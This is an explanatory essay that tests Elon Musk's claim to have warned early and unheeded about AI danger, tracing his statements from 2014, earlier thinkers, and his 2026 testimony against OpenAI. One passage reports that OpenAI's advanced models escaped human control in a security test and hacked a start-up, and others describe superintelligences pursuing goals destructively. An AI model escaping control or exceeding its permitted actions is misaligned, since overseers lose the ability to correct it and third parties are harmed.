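# Elon Musk's claim to be an ignored early warner about AI danger

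## What Musk claims and what would confirm it

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, says that he began warning about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) long ago and that the people he warned did not listen. In November 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I've been somewhat of a Cassandra on the subject for over a decade." He has since repeated the claim under oath at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI and on his social network X. In September 2026 he reposted his 2014 warning there and noted that it was twelve years old, as Карымова reported in *Маск напомнил о своем давнем предупреждении об угрозе искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

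The setting of the 2023 remark affects what it means. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Fridman had asked how Musk's companies could help keep the development of advanced AI from becoming a race. Musk replied that he had been pushing for some kind of regulatory oversight for a long time, and the sentence about Cassandra came next. He went on to propose an objective third party, something like a referee, that could look into what the leading developers were doing and voice concerns in public, even if it had no power to enforce anything. So "the subject" may be the danger of AI or, more narrowly, the need for someone to oversee it. (Musk then spent several minutes complaining about the regulators of his rockets, including a story about playing recorded sonic booms to a seal in headphones.)

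In Greek myth, the god Apollo gave the gift of prophecy to Cassandra, a daughter of King Priam of Troy. When she broke her promise to become his lover, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her prophecies, though they remained true. "Ever since that fault I could persuade no one of anything," she says in Aeschylus' tragedy *Agamemnon*, in the translation on the Perseus Digital Library. The chorus answers that to them, at least, her prophecies seem true enough, but nobody in the play prevents the murders she foretells.

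Musk's Cassandra claim is that he warned early and correctly about AI and that people did not heed him. For the comparison to hold, he must have been both right and disbelieved, and being disbelieved does not show that he was right. The Trojans rejected Cassandra's true prophecies because of Apollo's curse, but outside the myth people often reject a warning because the evidence for it is thin. Musk also had money and companies, so he could act on his own warning, as he did, while Cassandra could only speak.

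### Musk's career in AI

Musk, who came to AI from the car and rocket businesses, was an early investor in DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google later bought. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) announced Musk and the investor Sam Altman as its co-chairs and said that its donors, including both men, had committed $1 billion. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said he left because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and his departure would remove a potential future conflict.

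OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT more than four years later, and it became very popular. In May 2023 Musk told CNBC that he had been "a huge idiot" about leaving before the company took off. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI, as Pastis reported in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (2023). xAI had just released its chatbot, Grok, when Musk spoke with Fridman, and the two tried it out during the interview. Musk was therefore speaking both as someone who had warned about AI and as the owner of a new AI competitor.

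According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired the parent company of X in March 2025, and SpaceX, where Musk is founder, chief executive and chairman, acquired xAI in February 2026. Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) that xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026. The company was called xAI during most of the events relevant here.

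### What the warnings were about

Three terms come up throughout the debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. OpenAI's founders described nearly the same standard in 2015 when they wrote of "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

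The arrival of AGI and an AI catastrophe are separate events, and either could happen without the other. The distinction matters because Musk has warned about several different things. In a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he compared developing AI to summoning a demon that the summoner wrongly expects to control. At a 2017 meeting of the National Governors Association, he told US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and talked about robots that learn too quickly and become uncontrollable. He also raised the spread of misinformation. Later that year he wrote on Twitter (now X) that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of any third world war. Pastis collected all of these warnings. A war between states racing to build AI is a very different event from a machine escaping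 its makers, so evidence for one may have no bearing on the other.

### The five parts of the claim

Musk's claim to be an ignored early warner consists of five statements: he was early, he warned governments, he warned his peers in technology, they did not heed him, and he was right. Some of these can be true while others are false.

Whether Musk was early depends on when he first gave the warning and whom he is compared with. "Over a decade" before November 2023 means 2013 at the latest, and the MIT speech came a year after that. A post, letter or recording from 2013 or before would confirm his exact words. Without one, he would need only a small correction, to "nearly a decade". Musk has also said that he was thinking about AI safety before 2014, according to Express News' *اے آئی کا بڑھتا خطرہ* (2026), but thoughts he kept to himself would not be a warning. The comparison matters more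 than the date. If a scholar published the same warning years before him, Musk was not the first to give it, but he could still have been early among the heads of large companies, who reach people that scholars do not.

His speech to the governors is good evidence that he warned people in government, since he gave it in public and called for regulation of AI. His warnings to national leaders in private meetings are harder to confirm. An official's notes, a briefing paper or another participant's memory would support his account, while a participant who remembered a different topic would count against it. It also matters whether he only told officials that AI is dangerous or gave them a proposal they could accept or refuse, such as having a regulator inspect AI laboratories.

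Musk's claim about his peers depends partly on who they were and what they already thought. Musk told Fridman that he had talked about AI safety with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and that Page did not care about it, at least at the time. Letters or emails between the two, or Page's own account, could confirm or contradict this. Many of the people Musk talked to may have already shared his concern, in which case he did voice a warning but was hardly alone in his concern.

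"Not heeded" is the vaguest of the five, because a warning can succeed at three levels. People can hear it, as when newspapers report it or an official agrees to a meeting. It can persuade them that the danger is real. And they can act on it, as when a legislature passes a law or a laboratory changes how it builds its systems. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The governors heard Musk in 2017, since he was their speaker. Evidence that they believed him would have to come from what they said afterwards, and evidence that they acted from what their states did. Musk could take credit for a new law only if it had some link to him, because others were also warning about AI and ChatGPT alarmed many people without his help.

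OpenAI's founding is some evidence against the claim that nobody listened. In the announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it is hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly", and donors offered money. The announcement doesn't show whether Musk had persuaded any of them. If he means that nobody heeded him, a single person he persuaded is enough to refute the claim. If he means that governments did not do what he asked, the test is to compare his requests with what governments did. The referee he described to Fridman is a useful request to check because he asked for so little, only that it have access to the laboratories and a public voice.

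The hardest part of Musk's claim to settle is whether he was right about the danger. AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale he describes, but that does not refute him, since a risk can be real and still not come to pass. Rapid progress in AI does not prove him right either, because many people who expected the technology to become powerful did not expect it to be deadly. One can check for earlier signs of danger, such as whether developers have lost control of their systems. *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (The News International, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up. This supports the part of Musk's warning about control, though the incident fell far short of the end of civilization. The day before OpenAI's disclosure, Musk had recorded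 an interview in which his attitude to AI was to "enjoy the ride".

Forecasts with dates allow a stricter test. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted that by the end of 2027 it would do anything digital at a superhuman level. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), a critical essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, includes both forecasts. A missed date would count against Musk's sense of timing but would be little evidence about the size of the danger, and a correct one would not show that AI is going to harm anyone.

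### From the record to what he does now

Musk's defenders can argue from the Cassandra claim that he is justified in building AI himself because he warned early and was ignored. This conclusion does not follow even if all five parts of the claim are true. It also needs the counterweight argument, which holds that a worried person should build AI so that less careful developers do not control it alone. That argument depends on present facts, above all whether Musk's company is more careful than its rivals and whether its entry makes the race safer or faster.

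The reasoning is older than xAI. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In August 2026 Musk was still explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of his reason. A sound version of the argument would justify xAI whether or not anyone had ignored Musk in 2014. Having been right about the danger might make him a better judge of it, but his engineers would not be more careful as a result.

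### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence that Musk gave a warning is a document, recording or post from the time he gave it. A recording of a speech proves what he said and when, but not why. A businessman might use the same words to call for oversight of AI whether he is frightened of it or wants to slow down a competitor.

Musk's later accounts of his warnings are weaker evidence of what he said at the time, though they are good evidence of how he tells the story now. Memories change, and people tend to make their own part look better. For example, Musk told Fridman that he had provided all of OpenAI's funding in the beginning, over $40 million, but the 2015 announcement lists eight other donors. These accounts could both be accurate if the other donors had pledged money but not yet paid it. Checking this would require the payment records.

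Musk testified under oath that he had met President Barack Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Unlike a podcast interview, testimony carries a penalty for lying, but a witness may still have a lot to gain, and Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. The question was fair, because an interested party's claim needs independent support. A lack of support is only weak evidence that he is wrong, since private conversations often leave no record.

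The same caution applies to his opponents. In 2018 OpenAI attributed Musk's departure to a possible conflict with Tesla. It later wrote, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, that he had demanded majority ownership and absolute control in autumn 2017, and had said in early 2018 that the company would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. OpenAI was in a bitter dispute with Musk when it published this later account. The 2018 announcement is closer to the events, but it may be incomplete too, because OpenAI was being polite about a donor it expected to keep giving. Letters and emails from those months would be better evidence than either account.

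Musk's conduct is evidence about whether he is sincere, but not about whether AI is dangerous, just as a doctor's smoking is not evidence about lung cancer. He called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and launched xAI within months, so a critic may reasonably doubt that he meant what he said. A defender can answer that he had concluded the race would go on without him. How xAI tests and releases its models is better evidence of his sincerity than his founding of the company, because the defender's argument could excuse him for entering the race but not for being careless once he was in it.

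## Musk's public statements and the growth of the story that he was ignored

Musk's first known public remarks about the dangers of AI date from 2014. A writer for Emerj, a website about AI in business, noticed that most articles on the subject quoted other articles, so he found the original posts and videos and listed them by date. The earliest is an *Inc.* magazine video dated April 12, 2014. In a playful conversation with Musk, the investor Steve Jurvetson mentions that SpaceX has named its data center Cyberdyne Systems, after the company in the *Terminator* films whose AI turns on humanity. The writer asked readers to send him anything earlier, and the video was still first on his list when he last updated it in April 2017.

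### The warnings of 2014 to 2018

Musk began by warning about AI without asking anyone to do anything in particular. On June 17, 2014, the hosts of a CNBC program asked him about his investment in Vicarious, a small AI company. He replied that he had invested in Vicarious and DeepMind "to just keep an eye on what's going on" and not to make a profit, as Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. He said that AI could turn out badly, mentioning *Terminator*, and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were "good, not bad" (Fortune, 2017). When the hosts asked what anyone could do about it, he said he didn't know.

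On August 3 he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes," he added. In another post he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but he thought this increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) His comparison with nuclear weapons, which he brought back in 2026, was vivid, but he hedged it with "potentially" and did not say who should be careful or what they should do differently.

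He argued his case more fully at a *Vanity Fair* conference on October 6. He said a superintelligence could be dangerous even if nobody had built it to do harm, because it might pursue a harmless goal in a terrible way. His example was a system with the goal of getting rid of spam email, which might decide that the best method was to get rid of people. He was especially worried about a system that could keep improving itself. He also said that machine intelligence was advancing much faster than almost anyone realized, even in Silicon Valley.

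In Emerj's list, Musk's first request for a policy came on October 24, at the MIT symposium where he compared AI to a demon. An audience member had asked whether he planned to enter the field and whether the technology was nearly ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He then said he was "increasingly inclined" to want "some regulatory oversight", possibly at both the national and international level. He made the demon comparison in the next sentence, and it got most of the attention.

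Some of the coverage made Musk's request sound firmer than it was. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that he had called for an international regulatory framework. Musk had said, much more tentatively, that he was "increasingly inclined" toward regulation. This wording suggests that he was still making up his mind in October 2014, so he is unlikely to have been campaigning for regulation for years by then.

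In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and signed its open letter on the subject. In March, at the Boao Forum in China, he told Robin Li, the head of the Chinese internet company Baidu, that people should put vastly more effort into making AI safe than into advancing it. He compared the problem to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and hard to contain. He added that he wanted to be "really clear" that he was not against the advancement of AI. In February 2017, at a summit in Dubai, the host asked him for three pieces of advice for the 139 government representatives there. His first was to watch AI's development closely and make sure that researchers did not get carried away. All of this is in Emerj's list.

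Musk was also working on an engineering remedy that required no action from governments. In April 2017 he wrote that the aim of Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, was "to avoid AI becoming other". He thought machines would be less likely to leave people behind if people could merge with them.

Musk's two best-known posts of 2017 are about the danger of AI. On August 12, while the United States and North Korea were trading threats of war, he told his followers that they should be concerned about AI safety because AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea." In a follow-up post he argued that governments should regulate AI as they do cars, planes, food and drugs. On September 4 he warned about a third world war in response to an article about Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, who had predicted that the country leading in AI would rule the world. That post, which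 Pastis reproduced, ends with "imo" (in my opinion), and Musk proposed no remedy in it. The national regulation he wanted in August would do little about a race between countries, since a government that fears losing has a reason to regulate its own laboratories lightly.

In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, Musk said AI is "far more dangerous than nukes", this time without the word "potentially". (OnRecord, a website that collects quotations, wrongly lists the remark under January 2020.) He called the lack of oversight insane and proposed a public body that would first find out what AI developers were doing and then supervise them.

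Musk had already made much the same proposal to the state governors in July 2017, but that was three years after his "I don't know". For most of that time he was far more specific about what could go wrong than about what anyone should do. Before he made a proposal, being ignored could mean that people did not share his alarm, but hardly that they had refused a request.

### How the story changed

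On September 7, 2018, six months after SXSW, Musk told the comedian Joe Rogan on Rogan's podcast that he had tried for years to convince people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that this had been futile. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Rogan is the first to say the famous phrase "Nobody listened," after comparing Musk's account to a scene in a film about robots taking over. Musk then repeats the words. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga*, a South African article whose title refers to the cannabis Musk smoked on the show, ran the sentences together as a single quotation from Musk. The article did mention Rogan's film comparison, and it noted that Musk was not the first notable person to give such a warning.

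Musk soon qualified his claim that "nobody listened". He mentioned having met Barack Obama and said that Obama "certainly listened". He attributed the lack of a response to people not quite understanding the danger, thinking it was far away, or not knowing what to do about it. His main complaint was that regulation took too long. He said that the car industry had fought rules on seat belts for more than a decade, and that with AI there would not be a decade to spare. He wanted a government committee to study the technology before anyone wrote rules for it. "Nobody listened" seems to have meant that no government had set up such a committee or passed such rules.

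In the 2018 version, Musk was also modest about whether he was right. "It could be terrible and it could be great," he told Rogan, although he was sure that humans would not control it. He worried about AI less than before, because he had become more fatalistic. Five years later he called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", which implied that his warnings were right, since Cassandra's prophecies came true. In 2018 he said he had tried "for years". In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview of November 2023 he said "over a decade", the first time in these interviews that he gave a number.

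In 2025 Musk returned to Rogan's show and said he had long been urging people to slow AI down and not to race one another. He now put the period at "20 plus years" (quoted in Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk*). That would mean he had started by 2005, before SpaceX had launched a rocket or Tesla had sold a car. The period he claimed was about ten years longer than the one he had given in the Fridman interview about two years earlier.

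The content of the warning had changed as well. Musk now said that AI most needed to be "maximally truth-seeking", and he criticized Google's Gemini for producing pictures of America's founding fathers as women of various races. He argued that a very powerful AI taught to value diversity above all else could do terrible things. This can be compared to the spam example of 2014, in which a machine also pursues the wrong goal too far. But he was not talking about chatbots' political opinions in 2005 or 2014.

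Even "slow down" appears to be a later addition. In the statements that Emerj quotes from 2014 to April 2017, Musk asks for care, oversight and more work on safety, but he never asks developers to slow down. Moving most of the effort from building AI to making it safe would arguably have slowed it down in practice. His central request has been fairly steady. The public body he proposed at SXSW, the committee he described to Rogan and the referee he described to Fridman would all be outsiders with the right to look into the laboratories. He deserves credit for that consistency, which goes back to at least the governors' meeting of 2017, or to 2014 if one counts his vaguer remark at MIT.

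In September 2026, Musk again dated his warning accurately when he reposted his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and counted twelve years. He was supporting a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow down the development of more powerful models. But some of the press misquoted the warning. Semana's *Elon Musk vuelve a alertar sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quoted the old post as a statement that AGI "represents" a significantly greater risk than nuclear weapons. In 2014, Musk wrote "potentially" and did not mention AGI.

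On September 14 he claimed an earlier start. "I CONTRIBUTED to Bostrom's Superintelligence book," he wrote in a post that Express News reproduced, adding that Bostrom thanks him by name in the foreword. "I was thinking about AI safety long before 2014." Musk gives the earliest dates in long, relaxed conversations and returns to 2014 when he has the old post in front of him, so his starting date has not moved back steadily. That looks more like ordinary exaggeration than planned deception, but "20 plus years" still overstates how long he has warned publicly by about a decade.

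### Before 2014

Musk's September post is about what he was thinking, which is harder to check than what he said in public, but three pieces of evidence are relevant.

Musk says he made a list in college of the things that would most affect the future of humanity. Later versions of the list have five items. Business Insider's *5 things Elon Musk believed would change the future of humanity* quotes him as naming the internet, sustainable energy, space exploration, artificial intelligence and the rewriting of human genetics. He gave a similar list when Sam Altman interviewed him for Y Combinator's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. At Stanford in October 2015 he described AI and genetics as double-edged swords.

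But Musk had given a version of the list years earlier, in a June 2008 museum interview with Barry Hurd. He told Hurd that he had asked himself in college what the really big problems were. The Henry Ford's *Transcript of a Video Oral History Interview with Elon Musk* (2009) gives the ones he thought most important as the internet, sustainable energy and space exploration, with no mention of AI.

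The versions may be consistent. When Musk gives the longer list, he says that only the internet, energy and space seemed definitely positive. In 2008 he was explaining why he had started a rocket company, so he may have left out the areas he had decided not to work on. Still, the omission is odd for someone who now remembers warning people about AI from 2005 or before. Even the longer list shows only that Musk, like many other students, expected AI to be important.

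Another piece of evidence is a conversation with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk got warning AI could destroy Mars colony* (2023) says that in 2012 Hassabis told Musk his plan to colonize Mars would not work, because AI could destroy the colony too. Musk reportedly "lost the powers of speech". The article took the story from Business Insider and appeared eleven years after the event, so the details may be unreliable. The story does fit with Musk's CNBC interview of June 2014, in which a host suggested escaping to Mars if all else failed and Musk answered that the AI would chase people there pretty quickly.

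Musk says that he warned his peers in technology, but if this story is true, one of those peers, who was building AI for a living, warned him. The story is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he had been warning about AI since 2005. The simpler reading is that he had not thought much about the danger before 2012, though perhaps he had long worried about AI in general and was surprised only by the point about Mars. According to Inquirer Technology, the exchange made him a loud critic of AI, and the order of events is consistent with that. He talked with Hassabis in 2012, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, and spoke out later that year.

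The remaining evidence is Bostrom's book, and Musk is mostly right about it. It names him, though in the acknowledgements rather than a foreword. Bostrom thanks several dozen people in that alphabetical list, including Hassabis, for discussions that helped him clarify his thinking.

Musk seems to have been answering people who thought that he got his worries from reading *Superintelligence* when it came out. The acknowledgement is a good answer to them, because Bostrom must have talked with him before the book went to press in 2014. "Contributed" is also fair if it means taking part in conversations. But the acknowledgement does not show that Musk wrote any of the book, that its arguments came from him, or which of the two men did more to persuade the other. It also places him in a large group of people who were already discussing the subject. Private talks with a philosopher who had been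 publishing on the danger for over a decade are evidence that Musk was interested in it, but they are a poor example of warning people who would not listen.

### Who warned earlier

Musk's 2014 arguments all had precedents. His spam example has the same structure as one Bostrom gave in 2003, in which a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity to use the atoms. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had described the underlying problem in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that people might be unable to interfere with a machine once it was running, because it acted so much faster than they did. They therefore had to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

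Musk's worry about machines that improve themselves goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it would tell them how to keep it under control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded an institute on the subject in 2000, argued over the following years that an AI would not care about people unless its makers worked out how to make it care before they built it. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted his view that an AI could go from modest to overwhelming abilities too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. Musk took Yudkowsky's side of this argument in 2015, when he told Robin Li that AI might far surpass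 human intelligence soon after reaching it.

Some people predicted superhuman machines without warning against them. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1999 that machines could eventually displace humanity and that people would be wise to bow out when they could no longer contribute. Unlike Moravec, Musk thought this displacement would be bad.

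By 2014, institutions were also warning about AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was two years old when it put Musk's MIT remarks on its website. The journalist James Barrat had published *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on the danger, in 2013. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted that Musk recommended that book too. To his credit, he was quite open in 2014 about learning from other people's work.

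Musk was not the first famous person to warn about AI that year. In the spring, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published an article about superintelligent machines. One of them was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The four wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. Their article came out within weeks of Musk's joking video with Jurvetson and well before his post about nuclear weapons. In its report on the MIT talk, the Daily Dot mentioned the stir Hawking had caused.

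People in the technology business had also spoken up earlier. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous work. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, helped found CSER in 2012.

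Musk was early, however, compared with the heads of other large companies. He was running both Tesla and SpaceX in 2014, when few people in a similar position were giving such warnings. Of the four technology leaders whose remarks Wright collected in 2026, he was the first to warn. Altman said in June 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's statement is from 2022. The fourth, Larry Page, argued in 2015 that digital life was a desirable next step in evolution. The Emerj writer, who knew the older literature well, thought nobody had done more than Musk to get the danger into the news.

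Musk was early to warn about AI among chief executives and celebrities, by months in some cases and years in others. He was later than several people who were building AI or investing in it, and decades later than the mathematicians who first worked out what might go wrong. The post he revived in 2026 as evidence of his early warning begins by recommending a book by someone who had raised the concern before him.

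## What testimony and documents show about his warnings to officials and peers

The main sources for what Musk told a president or a fellow executive in private are his sworn testimony in the spring of 2026 and the emails made public through the same lawsuit. Most of the emails were written years before the case was filed.

### The trial as a source

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing the two men of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was also a defendant. Musk wanted the court to make the defendants pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion, to undo the company's for-profit structure, and to remove both men from its leadership, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

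The trial began in Oakland, California, in the last week of April 2026. Musk was the first witness and testified for three days. Other witnesses included Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had warned about AI with Stephen Hawking in 2014, testified as an expert witness. ABC News reported that he told the court the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage".

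Musk had a strong interest in appearing to care about safety, because a long history of worrying about AI gave him a motive for suing other than rivalry. His case rested on the story that he had paid for a charity to make AI safe and that others had taken it for profit. Questioned by his own lawyer, Steven Molo, he argued that AI would be safe only if people trying to make money from it did not control it, according to Axios. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

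His opponents had just as much reason to make him look insincere. Brockman revealed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial depended on "who the jurors are going to believe".

Gonzalez Rogers kept the jury from hearing a debate about whether Musk's warnings were right. On Musk's last morning on the stand, before the jurors came in, she told the lawyers, "We aren't going to get into issues of catastrophe or extinction." Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported in The Verge that Musk's side was unhappy about this. Molo protested that everyone could die because of AI. The judge replied that it was ironic for Musk to have a company in the same field, and that plenty of people probably "don't want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".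 NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* includes the exchange. By then Musk had told the jurors that AI "could kill us all", but neither side could call experts to argue the point. The judge also excluded the safety details of particular products, which spared Musk most questions about Grok.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" showed that he had missed the three-year time limit. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so they did not decide why Musk had founded or left it. Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and said he would appeal (The Philadelphia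 Inquirer, 2026).

The trial allowed one check on Musk's memory. In 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, but on the stand he put the figure at $38 million and said that this was still a lot of money. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's own totals, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. His statement to Fridman that he had provided all the funding in the beginning can only be right if he meant a short initial period. Musk more than doubled a sum that his accountants could have looked up, which is a reason for caution about his memory of conversations that nobody wrote down.

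### The meeting with Obama

Musk has described his private meeting with Barack Obama several times. In 2018 he told Joe Rogan that the president "certainly listened". In April 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president "not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, but to encourage AI regulation". Mollman (2023) reproduced the post in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*.

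Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), gives the fullest account of the meeting with Obama. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, he dates it to May 2015 and writes that Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but Musk realized that the subject would not become important enough for the president to act on it.

At the trial Musk testified, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI." He said he had spent an hour on the subject and asked for no favors for his companies, according to Kastle FM. Molo had gone further in his opening statement, telling the jury that Musk had lobbied governments to regulate AGI and giving the Obama meeting as an example. "But the government was not stepping up," he said, according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'*.

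In each of the detailed versions, Musk met Obama alone and talked about AI instead of his businesses. They differ on whether he encouraged regulation, which would be a vague request, or "just" warned Obama. This affects how much blame Obama deserves, since he couldn't have refused a request Musk never made. None of the versions includes details of what Obama was supposed to regulate or how.

The Barack Obama Presidential Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)* describes 541 photographs, some of which show Musk at the White House in April 2014 and again on May 21, 2015, which matches Isaacson's date. In one picture Obama is holding that week's issue of *Bloomberg Businessweek*, which has a photograph of Musk as a boy on the cover, so the two men probably talked at least briefly about something other than AI. The library also has photographs of a White House dinner for scientific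 leaders in March 2015, and Mollman's article mentions another dinner, in San Francisco that February. Neither dinner fits Musk's description of a one-on-one meeting.

The subject of the meeting is much harder to confirm. The library's catalogue doesn't record what the two discussed. Savitt pressed this point, asking whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety, and whether there were any press reports or White House statements. Neither Axios nor Lopatto and Robertson recorded Musk naming one.

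Savitt's questions were less damaging than they sounded. In 2011 the Center for Public Integrity examined the White House visitor logs and found that they revealed little about the purpose of nearly half of more than 300 private meetings with Obama, so a blank entry for Musk would have been ordinary. Reporters also had less reason to ask about AI in 2015 than they do now. Musk's later meetings in Washington are better documented. Visitor logs show him in the West Wing on September 13, 2023, and a White House official said he had discussed AI with President Biden's technology aides (Fortune, 2024). The same day, according to someone in the room, Musk warned US senators behind closed doors about risks to civilization (Edgerton, 2023, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*).

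A comparable source for the 2015 meeting would be Obama, an aide or a briefing paper. The public has been able to request Obama's presidential records since January 2022, so a briefing paper could still turn up if one exists.

Emails from the following weeks give Musk some indirect support. On May 25, four days after the White House visit, Altman emailed him proposing an AI lab and promised that it would "aggressively support all regulation". In June Altman discussed the timing of a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for rules on AI, and offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied, "Agree on all." This exchange is in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits. Musk was clearly thinking about AI regulation that spring, so it would be surprising if he had an hour alone with the president and did not bring it up. However,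 Musk is the only source for the claim that he talked about little else.

Savitt also asked Musk whether he had ever posted about AI regulation. Musk could not say offhand, but he had done so several times, including in August 2017 and April 2023.

### The governors in July 2017

Musk warned the National Governors Association about AI in public, so no testimony is needed to establish that he did. He was answering questions from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, on July 15, 2017, in Providence, Rhode Island. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported that Musk called for swift and decisive government intervention to oversee AI development.

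To support his warning, Musk told the governors, "I have access to the very most cutting edge AI," and said he thought people should be really concerned. The claim was plausible because he was a founder of OpenAI, but the governors could not check it and had to take his word for how dangerous the technology was.

Some of the politicians there doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development, according to Domonoske (2017). Musk answered that the government should first gain "insight" into the actual state of AI research. He expected rules to follow easily after that, because people who understood what was going on would be "extremely afraid".

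Asking governments to study AI was a far smaller request than the rules Musk had first called for, and he made it only after the governors objected. A governor could have asked a university to do the study without passing a law, and even a skeptic could have agreed to it without sharing Musk's fears. Three weeks later, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) presented the idea as "a dose of pragmatism" in Musk's usually dire views.

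Some AI researchers objected instead to Musk's priorities. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quotes one who agreed that governments should start regulating AI at once, but wanted them to deal with "the stupid AI we have today". He was worried about biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the loss of privacy.

People were questioning Musk's motives before he broke with OpenAI and founded xAI. Domonoske cited an article by the journalist Maureen Dowd, who reported that critics thought he was mainly interested in "buffing his brand".

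### Larry Page and the fight over DeepMind

Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone unfairly biased toward his own species and, in this case, against digital forms of life. Musk was at his most animated when he told this story, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*.

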